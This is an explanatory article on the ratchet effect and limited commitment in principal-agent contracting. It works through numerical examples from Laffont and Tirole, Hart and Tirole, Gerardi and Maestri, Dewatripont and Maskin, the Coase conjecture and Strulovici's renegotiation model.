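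### Why small lies pay

Suppose α = δ = 1 and the regulator lets the firm keep every dollar it saves in the first period. Each firm then chooses an effort of 1, and its cost of β − 1 reveals its type. If a firm instead imitates one whose β is higher by 0.1, it reduces its effort to 0.9. It loses 0.1 in money and saves 0.095 in disutility, for a net loss of 0.005. In the second period, the regulator overestimates the firm's β by 0.1 and pays it 0.5, the disutility of an effort of 1. The firm needs an effort of only 0.9, with a disutility of 0.405, so it earns 0.095, which is 19 times its first-period loss.

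A smaller lie gives the firm an even larger gain relative to its loss. If the firm exaggerates its β by 0.01, it loses 0.00005 now and gains 0.00995 later, about 200 times as much. The firm was already at its most profitable effort, so a small change in effort hardly affects its first-period profit. The loss therefore shrinks with the square of the lie's size, while the later rent shrinks only in proportion to it.

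The regulator might respond by rewarding low costs more steeply, so that even a small exaggeration is expensive. To see why this fails, take any scheme that is supposed to separate the types, and consider a firm that pretends its β is slightly higher than it is. Let m be the resulting change in its first-period profit per unit of exaggeration. The scheme has to deter two lies:

- Imitating a slightly less efficient firm changes first-period profit at the rate m and earns a later rent at the rate 1, which is worth δ today. Deterring this lie requires m + δ ≤ 0.
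- Imitating a slightly more efficient firm changes first-period profit at the rate −m and earns nothing later, because the firm quits. Deterring this lie requires m ≥ 0.

The two conditions can't both hold if δ is positive. If the reward for low costs is large enough to stop firms from exaggerating their β, every firm would rather understate β, collect the reward and leave. The full proof first shows that the chosen cost rises with β in any separating scheme, which guarantees that m exists for almost every type. It also rules out schemes that separate only the types within some smaller interval.

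Laffont and Tirole contrast this with standard signalling models, such as Michael Spence's model of workers who get education to prove their ability. In those models, a worker loses about as much by seeming slightly worse as they gain by seeming slightly better, so separation is possible. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm gains by seeming slightly worse, but it loses nothing later by seeming slightly better because it can quit.

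### Why cost targets must lie far apart

If the regulator can't separate every type, it might still sort firms into groups. In a partition equilibrium, the most efficient firms all meet one cost target, the next most efficient all meet a higher one, and so on. The regulator then learns only which group a firm belongs to.

Laffont and Tirole show that when the disutility of effort is αe²/2, any two targets in such an equilibrium must differ by at least δ/α. The firm at the border between two groups is indifferent between their targets, and a firm with a slightly higher β must prefer the higher one. This firm needs more effort than the border firm to meet either target. For each unit of β, the extra disutility is greater at the lower target by α times the gap between the targets, which makes the higher target more attractive. But the border firm would be the most efficient member of the higher-cost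 group and would earn the largest second-period rent there. That rent falls by one for each unit increase in β, which makes the higher target less attractive by δ. The first effect must be at least as large as the second, so the gap must be at least δ/α.

This gap is large because 1/α is the entire cost reduction from efficient effort. If δ = 1 and efficient effort saves $1 million on a project, any two targets must be at least $1 million apart. If the regulator allows only a finite list of targets, all more than δ/α apart, and the distribution of β satisfies the standard condition, a partition equilibrium exists, though firms may leave some targets unused. With smaller gaps, there may be no equilibrium in which firms sort into ordered groups or all meet the same target.

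### When the regulator already knows nearly everything

The regulator learns least when it is almost certain of the firm's type. If the possible values of β are close together, the efficient cost is nearly the same for every firm, so the regulator can set a single target at almost no loss. A second target would have to be a fixed distance from the first, and firms that met it would work far too hard or far too little. Any scheme that is better than a single target can therefore send only a tiny share of firms to a second one.

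This argument has one exception, because the minimum distance between two targets applies only if the least efficient firm that chooses each one is different. Laffont and Tirole construct an equilibrium in which the most efficient firms all choose the lower of two targets, while the others are indifferent and randomise between the two. The probabilities must keep the two targets equally profitable for each of these types, given what the regulator will infer. In general, an equilibrium of this kind involves "infinite reswitching", which means that as β rises, there is an endless sequence of types for which the two targets alternate as a best choice. It also involves pooling between types at nearly opposite ends of the range.

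Laffont and Tirole proved that when uncertainty is small, a single target is the best of the simple arrangements, in which firms either all pool or sort into ordered groups. They could not prove that it is the best of all possible arrangements.

The single target makes less efficient firms work harder than more efficient ones. Suppose that α = 1, that β is spread evenly over a range 0.2 wide, and that raising a dollar of public money costs society $1.25. Under full commitment, effort falls from 1 for the most efficient firm to 0.96 for the least efficient. Under the best single target, it rises from 0.88 to 1.08, because a less efficient firm has to work harder to reach the same cost. Average effort is 0.98 in both cases, so the ratchet effect shifts effort to the firms with the highest costs here without reducing the total. The least efficient firm even works harder than it would if the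 regulator knew its type. In the second period, the regulator offers the ordinary one-period scheme, and the more efficient firms work harder again.

A single target also gives firms no reason to cut their costs below it. Laffont and Tirole conclude that without commitment, a principal can offer only "low-powered" incentives, meaning that pay responds weakly to performance. Freixas and colleagues found a higher first-period bonus, but their planner has only two types to distinguish and can sometimes afford a bonus large enough to separate them.

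### How much depends on having a continuum of types

Any real population has a finite number of types, so it matters whether the result holds in that case. The principal can separate two types in the supplier example, which also shows what happens as the types become more alike.

Suppose the inefficient agent's unit cost is still 4, and the efficient agent's is lower by D and can be anything between 1 and 4. The efficient agent can then gain 6D in the second period by posing as inefficient, and the principal has to pay this in advance. An inefficient agent that takes the larger contract therefore earns D(qI + 6 − qE), which is positive unless qE exceeds qI by at least 6. This condition doesn't depend on D, so even if the two costs are almost identical, separation requires outputs of 9 and 3 and a payment of 36 for the 9 units.

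| Efficient agent's unit cost | Separation | Pooling | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38.5 | 38 | 40 |
| 3 | 34.75 | 36.5 | 37 |
| 3.9 | 31.8 | 36.005 | 36.01 |

In the first period, separation always costs the principal 4.5 more than pooling. The information it reveals is worth 5 in the second period when the efficient agent's cost is 2, but only 2.75 when that cost is 3 and about 0.3 when it is 3.9. Pooling is better when the efficient agent's cost is above about 2.24. At 3.9, the principal loses almost nothing by being unable to commit, as long as it doesn't try to learn the agent's type.

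Adding types between the two makes separation even harder. Suppose there are eleven possible costs, from 2 to 4 in steps of 0.2. To separate all eleven types, the outputs of any two neighbouring types must differ by at least the efficient quantity for the less efficient of the two, which is between 6 and 7.8 units. These ten minimum gaps add up to 69 units. The most efficient agent, whose efficient quantity is 8, would therefore have to make at least 69 units, a quantity with negative value to the principal.

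Laffont and Tirole prove the general version for their regulated firm. For any range of costs the regulator will consider, separation is impossible once the same interval contains enough types. Separation can be feasible with finitely many types, but the range of costs it requires grows without limit as the types get closer together, and with a continuum of types it is impossible. They also show that a single target beats any separating scheme when the firm's type, β, is almost but not perfectly constant, so the assumption that the type never changes is not essential.

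Even with only two types, a principal may be unable to separate them fully if agents can't vary their output much. Bisceglia and Piccolo (2021), in *On the Ratchet Effect in Competitive Markets*, study agents that produce either one unit or none. To separate the types, a principal has to hire only efficient agents in the first period, at a wage that covers their cost plus δ times the difference between the two types' costs. If δ is less than 1, this wage is too low for an inefficient agent to accept. At δ = 1 it equals the inefficient agent's cost, so the principal can no longer fully separate the types. A principal that could vary output would ask the efficient agent to produce more, but here one unit is the maximum.

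The agent's freedom to quit can cause similar trouble even when the agent has no private information at the start. In Bhaskar's model, neither side initially knows how hard a job is. If the agent shirks, the result is poor, and the principal, unaware of the shirking, concludes that the job is hard and offers better terms next time. Tying pay more strongly to results would deter shirking, but it would also encourage the agent to work harder than the principal intends. Good results would then convince the principal that the job is easy and lead it to offer worse terms, which the agent could avoid by quitting. Bhaskar proves that no first-period contract can induce any effort strictly between the minimum and the maximum. This is because the agent must either stay or quit, with nothing in between. Intermediate effort can become possible if the agent's outside option is uncertain and only the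 agent will learn its value, because small changes in the expected terms then change the probability of quitting only slightly. It also becomes possible if both sides can commit to a long-term contract, since the agent then can't quit to avoid the worse terms.

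## Does a longer future make agents more or less willing to reveal their type?

Suppose the second period of the supplier example counts for twice as much as the first, so δ = 2. An efficient agent that poses as inefficient makes a profit of 12 in the second period, which is worth 24 at the start, so the principal must pay it that much in advance to reveal its type. To stop inefficient agents from taking the money and leaving, the principal must make the two first-period outputs differ by 12 units, twice the gap at δ = 1.

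The principal's best way to separate the types is to have the efficient agent produce 12 units and the inefficient agent none. It pays the efficient agent 48, the cost of 12 units to an inefficient agent. Those units are also worth 48 to the principal (the last two lower the total value), so it gains nothing from either type in the first period. In the second period, which counts twice as much, it knows the agent's cost and earns 25 on average, for a total of 50. Pooling earns 18 + 2 × 20 = 58, and full commitment earns 60.

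| δ | First-period outputs under separation | Separation | Pooling | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 and 4 | 29.5 | 28 | 30 |
| 1 | 9 and 3 | 38.5 | 38 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 10.5 and 1.5 | 45.4 | 48 | 50 |
| 2 | 12 and 0 | 50 | 58 | 60 |

A longer future also makes the information more valuable, because a principal that knows the agent's cost earns 5δ more in the second period. But the advance payment costs the principal 6δ on average, a net loss of δ. Widening the gap between outputs costs a further (3δ − 2)²/2 once δ is above two thirds. At δ = 2, these losses are 2 and 8. Pooling costs the principal 2 compared with full commitment, however long the future is, because the principal loses 2 in the first period and nothing afterwards.

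Persuading only some of the efficient agents to reveal themselves doesn't help either. If half of them do, the principal's total is about 53.1.

### A seller that rents to the same buyer

In *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, Hart and Tirole (1988) studied such a relationship over many periods. In their rental model, a seller with no costs offers a buyer one unit of a good each period. The buyer's valuation is either high or low and never changes, and only the buyer knows it. The seller recognises the buyer from one period to the next and sets a price for the current period only. The discount factor between periods, δ, is less than 1.

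Suppose δ = 0.9 and the good is worth 5 per period to a high-value buyer and 3 to a low-value buyer. Consider a price that only a high-value buyer would accept. Accepting it reveals the buyer's valuation, so the seller charges 5 from then on and the buyer gains nothing more. A buyer that refuses goes without the good for one period, but the seller then believes that its valuation is low and charges 3 in every remaining period. By refusing, a high-value buyer would therefore gain 2 in each of those periods. If n periods remain after the current one, it will reveal itself only at a price of at most

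5 − 2(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

This is 5 in the last period, 3.2 in the second-to-last and 1.58 in the third-to-last. But a low-value buyer will accept any price below 3, so both types would accept 1.58, and acceptance wouldn't reveal the buyer's type.

The same happens with any two valuations whenever the sum in brackets exceeds 1. If the relationship never ends, the sum is δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 1 when δ is above one half. Acharya and Ortner (2017) note in *Progressive Learning* that the seller then learns nothing in equilibrium, and that if there is a final date, the seller can get the buyer to reveal information only in the last periods before it.

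Suppose the relationship lasts ten periods and the chance of a high valuation is 80%. The seller does best to charge 3 for the first eight periods, which both types pay. In the ninth it charges 3.2, which only a high-value buyer accepts, and in the tenth it charges 5 if the buyer accepted and 3 if not. (A seller more confident of a high valuation might start testing the buyer a little earlier.) Discounted to the start, the seller earns 20.0. If it could commit to its prices in advance, it would charge 5 throughout, never serve a low-value buyer and earn 26.1.

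The low price is efficient, because both types should use the good in every period. It only moves money from the seller to the buyer. If the chance of a high valuation were below 60%, the seller would charge 3 even with full commitment, so being unable to commit would not reduce its profit.

The seller's problem arises because it recognises its customer. Liang points out in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, lecture notes named after Hart and Tirole's paper, that a seller renting to anonymous buyers earns the full-commitment profit without making any promise. It can't raise the price for a buyer who paid 5 last time, so high-value buyers have no reason to hide how much they value the good. A sale leaves no later rent to raise, and Liang notes that a seller without commitment earns more by selling a durable good outright than by renting it to a known buyer, though less than it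 would with full commitment.

A limited promise from the seller would also make a high-value buyer more willing to reveal its type. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) defines a form of partial commitment in which the seller cannot raise its price once the buyer has bought at that price. In the rental example, a high-value buyer that accepted a price would keep its gain in every later period. With two periods still to come, it would reveal itself by accepting any price up to about 3.74, compared with 1.58 without the promise, and a low-value buyer would refuse to pay that much.

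### A firm and a worker with no final date

Most employers want a productive worker to do more than an unproductive one, so giving both the same contract is wasteful. Gerardi and Maestri (2020), in *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect*, study a firm and a worker who may deal with each other forever. The worker's cost per unit of quality is either low or high and never changes. Each period the firm offers a menu of contracts, each stating a quality between 0 and 1 and a payment for that period. A court can verify the quality. The worker chooses one contract or rejects them all, which ends the relationship permanently.

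The supplier example fits this model if the agent can make at most 10 units per period. The principal then always has two simple options:

- It can offer 6 units for 24 in every period. Both types accept, and the principal earns 18 per period.
- It can offer only 8 units for 16. An inefficient agent leaves at once, and an efficient one stays and earns no rent. If p is the probability that the agent is efficient, the principal expects 32p per period.

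The two options are equally good when p = 18/32, or 56.25%. In general, this threshold is the most the firm could earn per period from an unproductive worker if it knew the worker's cost, divided by the most it could earn from a productive one.

Gerardi and Maestri prove that as δ approaches 1, every equilibrium approaches one of these two outcomes. If the prior probability of an efficient agent is below the dividing line, the principal offers the pooling contract forever and learns nothing. If it is above the line, the principal dismisses the inefficient agent at the start. The table gives the principal's average gain per period.

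| Chance that the agent is efficient | Full commitment | Permanent pooling | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| 60% | 21 | 18 | 19.2 |
| 70% | 22.7 | 18 | 22.4 |
| 80% | 25.6 | 18 | 25.6 |

From 75% upwards, the principal would turn away inefficient agents even if it could commit, so commitment has no value. Between 56.25% and 75%, it turns them away only because it can't make binding promises. Efficient agents also lose out, as their earnings drop from 12 in every period just below 56.25% to nothing just above it.

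### Why a patient firm cannot sort its workers

The principal would like to identify both types and keep both, but an efficient agent that poses as inefficient gains 12 in every later period, worth 12δ/(1 − δ) in total. As in the two-period example, the principal has to pay the efficient agent this amount in advance, and the two types' outputs must differ by at least half as much, 6δ/(1 − δ), to keep inefficient agents from taking the payment and quitting. Since no agent can make more than 10 units, the outputs cannot differ by that much once δ exceeds 0.625. Gerardi and Maestri's general threshold is 1/(1 + q), where q is the efficient quality for the inefficient agent.

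The principal could still learn slowly, through contracts that both types accept with different probabilities, so that its belief shifts a little at a time. Gerardi and Maestri rule this out by working down from high beliefs. Above 75%, the principal certainly dismisses inefficient agents, and efficient ones earn nothing. If the belief is slightly below 75% and accepting a contract would push it above that level, an efficient agent that accepts gives up almost all its later profit. If inefficient agents could expect to stay long, an efficient agent would rather copy them, unless the contract came with a large payment. But then an inefficient agent would take the payment and quit. The principal therefore can't learn this way and also keep inefficient agents for long. Keeping them without learning earns less than dismissing them, so the principal dismisses them at this belief too. Gerardi and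 Maestri repeat this step down to 56.25%, where pooling becomes as profitable as dismissal.

If the principal's belief that an agent is efficient starts below 56.25%, it can reach that level only after choices that efficient agents make more often than inefficient ones. If dismissal followed, an efficient agent would earn no rent from then on. It would do better to copy an inefficient agent and keep earning 12 per period, so a patient principal never becomes confident enough to dismiss anyone.

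Less patient parties can do better. In the equilibrium that Gerardi and Maestri construct for a low discount factor δ, the firm offers two contracts each period. An unproductive worker always takes the first, while a productive one randomises between them until it takes the second, which reveals its type. If δ is low enough, the productive worker does so within a fixed number of periods. As δ approaches zero, the firm's profit approaches the full-commitment level.

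These results assume that a worker who rejects every offer never receives another one. Gerardi and Maestri show that if the worker can refuse and stay available, patient parties can sustain almost any division of the gains that respects the incentive constraints and leaves both sides some profit. The principal can earn nearly as much as with full commitment. In the supplier example, an efficient agent could reveal its cost immediately and still receive about 24 for 8 units in every later period. The agent would refuse a lower offer because refusing would lead both sides to expect terms that gave it almost the entire surplus, while accepting would lead them to expect it to earn almost nothing from then on.

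This kind of threat works only if the future is open-ended. If both sides knew which period was last, the principal would pay an agent it knew to be efficient only its cost in that period. Both sides would foresee this in the period before, so the threat would fail there too, and so on back to the start. That is why the buyer's ability to refuse and return doesn't help the seller in the ten-period rental example.

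### A cost that may change

Without commitment, separating two types can be cheaper for the principal when the agent's cost can change between periods. In the two-period supplier example, where δ is again the weight on the second period, suppose the agent has an 80% chance of keeping its first-period cost.

If the agent reveals that it is efficient, the principal will buy only from efficient agents in the second period, and the agent will earn no rent. If it reveals that it is inefficient, the principal will offer to buy 5.5 units from an agent whose cost is still high, which gives a rent of 11 to one whose cost has fallen. An efficient agent that poses as inefficient has an 80% chance of earning this 11, so it expects 8.8, compared with a certain 12 if its cost never changed. An inefficient agent now also loses something by posing as efficient, because it gives up a 20% chance of the same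 11, worth 2.2. With δ = 1, the first-period outputs therefore have to differ by only (8.8 − 2.2)/2 = 3.3, and the ordinary outputs of 8 and 4 already differ by 4.

| Chance that the cost stays the same | Smallest gap between outputs, δ = 1 | Smallest gap, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 12 |
| 95% | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 50% (independent) | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the weight of the second period still doubles the gap, but it matters little when the first cost says little about the second.

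A slight chance of change helps much less when there are many types close together. In Laffont and Tirole's regulation model, suppose the firm's second-period type is almost certain to be very near its first-period type. A regulator that had learned the first type could set a slightly generous cost target for the second project. Nearly every firm could meet it, and the firm would keep almost no rent. But a firm that had exaggerated its type by k could expect to save roughly k in effort on the second project. When Laffont and Tirole add the incentive constraints of two neighbouring types, they again find that the types' first-period costs must differ by a minimum amount that doesn't shrink with k, which is why a single target still beats any separating scheme. They do not show that a single target beats partial pooling.

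### Learning in bad times

The agent's type can also stay fixed while the value of its work changes. Acharya and Ortner study a principal whose benefit from a task depends on a productivity shock that both sides observe at the start of each period. The agent's cost never changes, and the agent either does the task or doesn't.

Suppose the agent's cost of doing the task is 2 or 4 with equal probability, and the task is worth 8 to the principal in good times and 3 in bad times. There are two periods, and the second counts double. Times are bad now, with a 40% chance of good times in the second period. In good times, a principal that hasn't learned the agent's cost will offer 4 so that both types accept. In bad times, it won't want to hire a high-cost agent.

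A low-cost agent that refuses to work now can therefore make a profit of 2 later, only if times improve. This is worth 2 × 40% × 2 = 1.6 at the start, so the agent will reveal its cost for a payment of 3.6. A high-cost agent will refuse that offer. The principal pays 3.6 for work worth only 3, but saves 1.6 on average by paying the low-cost agent less in good times. Its net gain is 1, which is the surplus from having a low-cost agent do the task in bad times.

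If the chance of good times were 60%, the principal would have to pay 4.4 for a low-cost agent to accept, and a high-cost agent would accept too. The principal would therefore make no acceptable offer in the first period, and even a low-cost agent would do no work, although the work would be worth more than it cost. If times were good at the start, the principal would pay either type 4 and learn nothing about the agent's type.

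Acharya and Ortner find that, with an infinite horizon, the principal can learn only in periods when it would not want to hire the highest-cost agent it still considers possible. The expected discounted number of later periods in which it would want to hire that agent must also be at most one. This is the same limit as in the rental model, except that it counts only those periods. A long future therefore need not prevent learning if those periods are rare or distant enough.

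The principal keeps what it learns in a bad period when times improve. If productivity keeps changing and each remaining pair of neighbouring types can be separated in some bad state, the principal eventually learns the agent's exact cost and takes the whole surplus. If no state allows this, it never learns the cost. The order of events can also have a permanent effect. If good times last forever once they arrive, a principal that went through a bad period first may pay a low-cost agent 2 from then on, while one that didn't will always pay 4.

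Acharya and Ortner compare these predictions with studies finding that workers become more productive after a recession and that recessions reduce pay for many years. Both findings fit the model, but they are only weak evidence that employers learn workers' costs in recessions, because fear of unemployment could also make people work harder and accept lower wages.

The model also assumes that once the principal knows the agent's cost, the parties follow the equilibrium that is best for the principal. This rules out the threats that protect the worker in Gerardi and Maestri's model when refusal isn't final.

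### When neither side knows at first

When a firm installs new equipment, its managers and workers may both be unsure how much output to expect. In Bhaskar's model of this uncertainty, an agent who shirks leads the principal to think the job is harder than it is.

The more periods remain, the longer the agent can profit from this mistake. Bhaskar describes a model he developed with George Mailath in which the agent chooses between high and low effort. They found that the difficulty of inducing high effort grows at least in proportion to the length of the relationship, so always demanding high effort eventually becomes unprofitable for the principal.

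The effect can go the other way if the principal can't impose losses on the agent. The agent may then earn a rent even when it is honest, and Bhaskar finds that for some parameter values concern for the future makes it work harder. Competition for the agent can have a similar effect. Laffont and Tirole contrast their agent, which may try to prove that it is inefficient, with the agent in a model by Bengt Holmström, which tries to prove that it is efficient. In Holmström's model, neither side knows the agent's ability at first, and a competitive market sets its later pay according to past performance.

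## What if a long-term contract is binding but both sides may agree to change it?

Suppose the principal and the agent sign a contract for both periods, and a court enforces it unless both agree to change it. The principal then cannot take back the rent promised to an efficient agent, but the parties will still agree to raise an inefficient agent's second-period output from 4 units to 6.

With δ = 1, an efficient agent that poses as inefficient can therefore earn 8 in the first period and 12 in the second. To make honesty equally profitable, the contract must give an efficient agent a total rent of 20, compared with 16 under full commitment.

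With one-period contracts, the principal had to pay for honesty in advance, which tempted inefficient agents to take the payment and then leave. A long-term contract lets the principal spread the rent over time, for example by paying 26 for 8 units in each period. An inefficient agent would lose 6 each period, so it has no reason to take this contract, and the first-period outputs can go back to 8 and 4. The principal expects 20 from the first period. In the second, the average surplus is 25 and the principal pays a rent of 12 half the time, which leaves 19. Its total is 39, between the 38.5 it earns with one-period contracts and the 40 with full commitment.

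The long-term contract helps the principal only when an inefficient agent would otherwise take the advance payment and leave. If δ is two thirds or less, the payment is too small to attract an inefficient agent, and the principal also earns 20 + 19δ with one-period contracts.

### Letting some efficient agents hide

Compared with full commitment, full separation now lowers the principal's payoff by δ, and pooling lowers it by 2. At δ = 2, both give the principal 58, and the principal can do better with a compromise between them.

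Suppose half of the efficient agents reveal themselves at once while the other half copy the inefficient agents' first-period output. An agent that makes the smaller quantity is then efficient with a probability of one third, and given that probability, the principal's best quantity for the inefficient type is 5 units. If the contract promises 5 units in the second period, the two sides will not renegotiate that quantity, because a larger one would cost the principal more in rent to the efficient agents still hiding their type than it would add in surplus.

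Agents that hide make the wrong quantity in the first period. The best quantity for them and the inefficient agents together is about 5.3 units, and the principal earns 18.67 in that period. It earns 19.75 in the second, which counts twice, for a total of about 58.2. If a share x of the efficient agents reveal themselves at first, the principal expects

16 + 4/(2 − x) + δ(20 − x²)

Full separation is best as long as δ is no more than 16/9. Above that, the principal wants fewer than half of the efficient agents to reveal themselves, and the share falls as the second period gets more weight. The share never reaches zero, because having a small share x reveal themselves adds about x to the first-period gain and takes away only δx² later.

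| δ | One-period contracts | Long-term contract open to renegotiation | Share of efficient agents revealed at first | Full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 100% | 30 |
| 1 | 38.5 | 39 | 100% | 40 |
| 1.5 | 48 | 48.5 | 100% | 50 |
| 2 | 58 | 58.2 | 38% | 60 |

The same compromise failed with one-period contracts because the principal had to set the two first-period outputs far apart to keep inefficient agents from taking the payment and leaving. Under a long-term contract, the principal doesn't have to separate the outputs this way.

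### Contracts that nobody will want to replace

Economists call a contract renegotiation-proof if the principal, knowing what the agent's behaviour has revealed so far, can never gain by proposing new terms that the agent would accept. The principal need consider only such contracts, because it can write any change it expects into the original contract.

Dewatripont and Maskin show how this works for a firm that buys insurance. The firm is averse to risk and the insurer isn't. They sign the contract before the firm privately learns whether times will be good or bad. The insurer sees only how many workers the firm employs in each of two periods, so the insurance payments can depend only on those numbers.

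The insurer should pay the firm in bad times, but a firm in good times would then want to claim that times are bad. Under full commitment, the best contract requires a firm that claims bad times to employ too few workers in both periods. This hurts a firm more in good times, because each additional worker would have produced more. In good times, employment is efficient.

If the firm initially employs different numbers of workers in good and bad times, the insurer can infer which times they are in. When times are bad, both sides then gain by raising second-period employment to the efficient level, which makes a firm in good times more tempted to pretend that times are bad. If the firm never randomises, only two kinds of contract remain possible. Either the firm initially employs the same number of workers in good and bad times, so the insurer learns nothing, or it employs the efficient number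 in the second period even when times are bad.

A firm that randomises opens up the ground between these two. Let β be the probability that a firm in good times at first employs as few workers as a firm in bad times. The insurer will not propose higher employment later if

β × pG × (θG − θB) × f ≥ pB × (θB × f − w)

Here pG and pB are the probabilities of good and bad times, and w is the second-period wage. One more worker in that period produces goods worth θG × f in good times and θB × f in bad times. The right-hand side is the expected surplus from hiring that worker in bad times. The left-hand side is the expected extra rent the insurer would have to leave to a firm hiding good times.

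Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, the wage is 1, and one more worker would produce 1.2 in bad times and 1.8 in good times. Hiring the worker adds 0.2 in bad times, but the insurer would have to concede 0.6 to a firm that is hiding good times. The insurer leaves the contract alone if β, the probability that a firm in good times claims bad times, is at least one third.

Under full commitment, all the private information is revealed in the first period. With renegotiation, some of it may stay hidden until the second, because the insurer's uncertainty keeps the promised underemployment credible. Dewatripont and Maskin prove that some hiding is worthwhile when the value of an extra worker falls slowly as employment rises. A small chance of hiding then supports a large cut in employment that wastes little.

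Dewatripont and Maskin trace the idea to Dewatripont's 1989 study of labour contracts over many periods, which considered only contracts without randomisation. Laffont and Tirole allowed randomisation in their 1990 procurement paper and worked out the full equilibrium for two periods. According to Dewatripont and Maskin, Laffont and Tirole also found that some pooling in the first period becomes desirable when the second is long enough.

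The freedom to renegotiate also makes inflexibility valuable, because the principal would earn the full 40 if the supplier could not adjust its output later. Dewatripont and Maskin note that inflexibility has a disadvantage when conditions differ between the periods or when the parties learn something new. The insurer and the firm may also prefer that the insurer not observe first-period employment.

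### The seller who competes with its own future prices

The economist Ronald Coase described a related problem in 1972. A monopolist that sells a durable good, such as a machine, wants to charge a high price. But once the buyers willing to pay the most have bought, it will want to cut the price for the rest, and buyers who expect this will wait. According to the Coase conjecture, a seller that cannot commit to future prices and can change them quickly loses its monopoly profit. It sells almost at once, at about the most that the least eager buyer would pay.

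Suppose a machine costs nothing to make and is worth 50 to a high-value buyer and 30 to a low-value buyer, and 80% of buyers have the high value. A seller that could commit would charge 50 and earn 40 on average. Without commitment, it will ask 30 as soon as it believes that only low-value buyers are left. If d is the discount factor between one offer and the next, a high-value buyer can gain 20d by waiting, so it will pay at most 50 − 20d now. The seller therefore expects

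0.8 × (50 − 20d) + 0.2 × 30d = 40 − 10d

If the seller can change its price once a year and d is 0.9, this is 31. If the seller can change its price every day, d is nearly 1 and it earns barely more than 30, which it could have earned by asking 30 at the start. In *Contract Negotiation and the Coase Conjecture*, Strulovici (2016) credits the general proof to Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson (1986) and stresses how hard the proof was even though each offer is just a price.

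The machine can't be sold twice, so there is nothing to renegotiate after a sale. Hart and Tirole found that a long-term rental contract open to renegotiation closely matches the sale of a durable good without commitment, even though the parties to a rental trade in every period.

In the earlier example, a buyer rents for ten periods, values the good at 5 or 3 per period, and has the high valuation with probability 80%. The seller earned 20.0 with one-period contracts and 26.1 with full commitment. Suppose the seller now offers a ten-period contract at a price of 5 in the first period and 3 in each of the other nine. A high-value buyer that refuses goes without the good for one period and then rents it at 3. This gives the buyer the same gain as accepting, so it may as well accept. A low-value buyer refuses, and the seller offers it a price of 3 from the second period on.

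The seller earns 20.5, the same as it would by selling the good outright for 21.5 in the first period and, if the buyer refused, cutting the price in the second period to what a low-value buyer would pay. In Hart and Tirole's model, too, a seller who rents under a renegotiable contract earns exactly as much as one who sells without commitment.

The contract protects a buyer who has accepted, because the seller can't raise the price to 5 again. But it can't help the seller refuse a low-value buyer, because both sides would gain from trading at 3 from the second period onward.

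A seller with many goods may escape Coase's problem. Suppose it sells a thousand different machines to one buyer, who values each at 50 or 30 independently, with the same 80% chance of 50. The seller doesn't know the buyer's value for any one machine, but it can be fairly sure that the values average about 46. Whitmeyer (2026), in *More Goods Means More Commitment*, proves that a seller who can offer all K goods together earns nearly this average on each one, even as d approaches 1, if K(1 − d) grows without limit. If offers become frequent much faster than the number of goods grows, revenue falls to 30 per good. The seller would also earn about 30 per machine if it negotiated each one separately and made frequent offers.

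### When the principal can keep making offers

In the two-period example, the principal has one chance to propose new terms. Strulovici points out that a limit like this is itself a form of commitment. If the parties had only ten chances to revise a contract before a single delivery, the principal would wait until the tenth to propose the full-commitment menu.

Strulovici therefore sets no limit on the number of rounds. In each round, the principal proposes a menu of contracts, and the agent either chooses from it or keeps the last contract it accepted. After each round, the talks end with probability η, in which case the parties carry out the contract they have. If η is 1, the principal's first offer is also its last, so it has full commitment. As η approaches zero, the talks become less and less likely to end before the principal can revise its offer.

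Strulovici proves that with two types, every equilibrium then approaches the same outcome, in which both types produce efficiently and the terms don't depend on how likely the principal thought each type was. In the supplier example, with a single delivery and no earlier contract, the principal ends up offering 8 units for 28 or 6 units for 24. An inefficient agent breaks even and an efficient one earns 12. The principal expects to earn 19, compared with 20 under full commitment.

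To see why, suppose the principal tries to hold an inefficient agent to 4 units to pay efficient agents less. If the talks end in that round, the principal loses 2 of surplus with an inefficient agent. It gains only if efficient agents accept a rent below 12. But they know that the principal will improve its offer later, and when η is tiny, they lose almost nothing by waiting another round. So the principal does best to offer nearly efficient terms straight away.

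Renegotiation never quite reaches full efficiency in a finite number of rounds. Buying x fewer than 6 units from an inefficient agent wastes x²/2, but it lowers the efficient agent's rent by 2x. As long as the principal thinks the agent may be efficient, a small enough cut in quantity is worth making.

The early offers are already close to efficient, so the parties have little left to renegotiate. Strulovici warns that a lack of visible renegotiation does not prove that renegotiation is difficult, since the parties may have allowed for it in the first contract.

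The Coase conjecture holds only in part here. Trade is efficient, but the principal earns 20 from an efficient agent and 18 from an inefficient one, whereas a seller of a single machine ends up charging everyone the same low price.

The outcome also depends on the initial contract. Suppose the parties already have a contract for 7 units. An efficient agent should make 8, and the principal can get the extra unit, which is worth 2.5, by paying the agent's cost of 2. An inefficient agent should make only 6 and will accept a payment that is 4 lower, while the principal loses output worth 3.5. Neither type wants the change meant for the other, so the principal keeps the whole gain of 0.5 in both cases.

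The same mathematics describes a relationship with no final date, in which a contract stays in force until the parties change it. Maestri (2017), in *Dynamic contracting under adverse selection and renegotiation*, studied such a relationship between a monopolist and a consumer. In equilibria where the monopolist's profit is as high as possible after every history, he found that the monopolist identifies high-type consumers gradually. As both sides become more patient, the monopolist loses the power to extract rent from high types by distorting what low types receive, and the distortions disappear. Strulovici reaches efficiency without considering only equilibria that favour the principal.

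For the supplier example, the table compares the principal's average gain per period in the patient limit with the results for one-period contracts in Gerardi and Maestri's model.

| Chance that the agent is efficient | Full commitment | Long-term contract open to renegotiation | One-period contracts, refusal final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| 60% | 21 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| 70% | 22.7 | 19.4 | 22.4 |
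| 80% | 25.6 | 19.6 | 25.6 |

Above 60%, the principal does better with the weaker contracts, because it can turn inefficient agents away for good when refusal is final. In Strulovici's model, the agent can keep negotiating, and the principal can't keep itself from making a better offer. Even a longer contract doesn't give the principal a way to end the negotiations.

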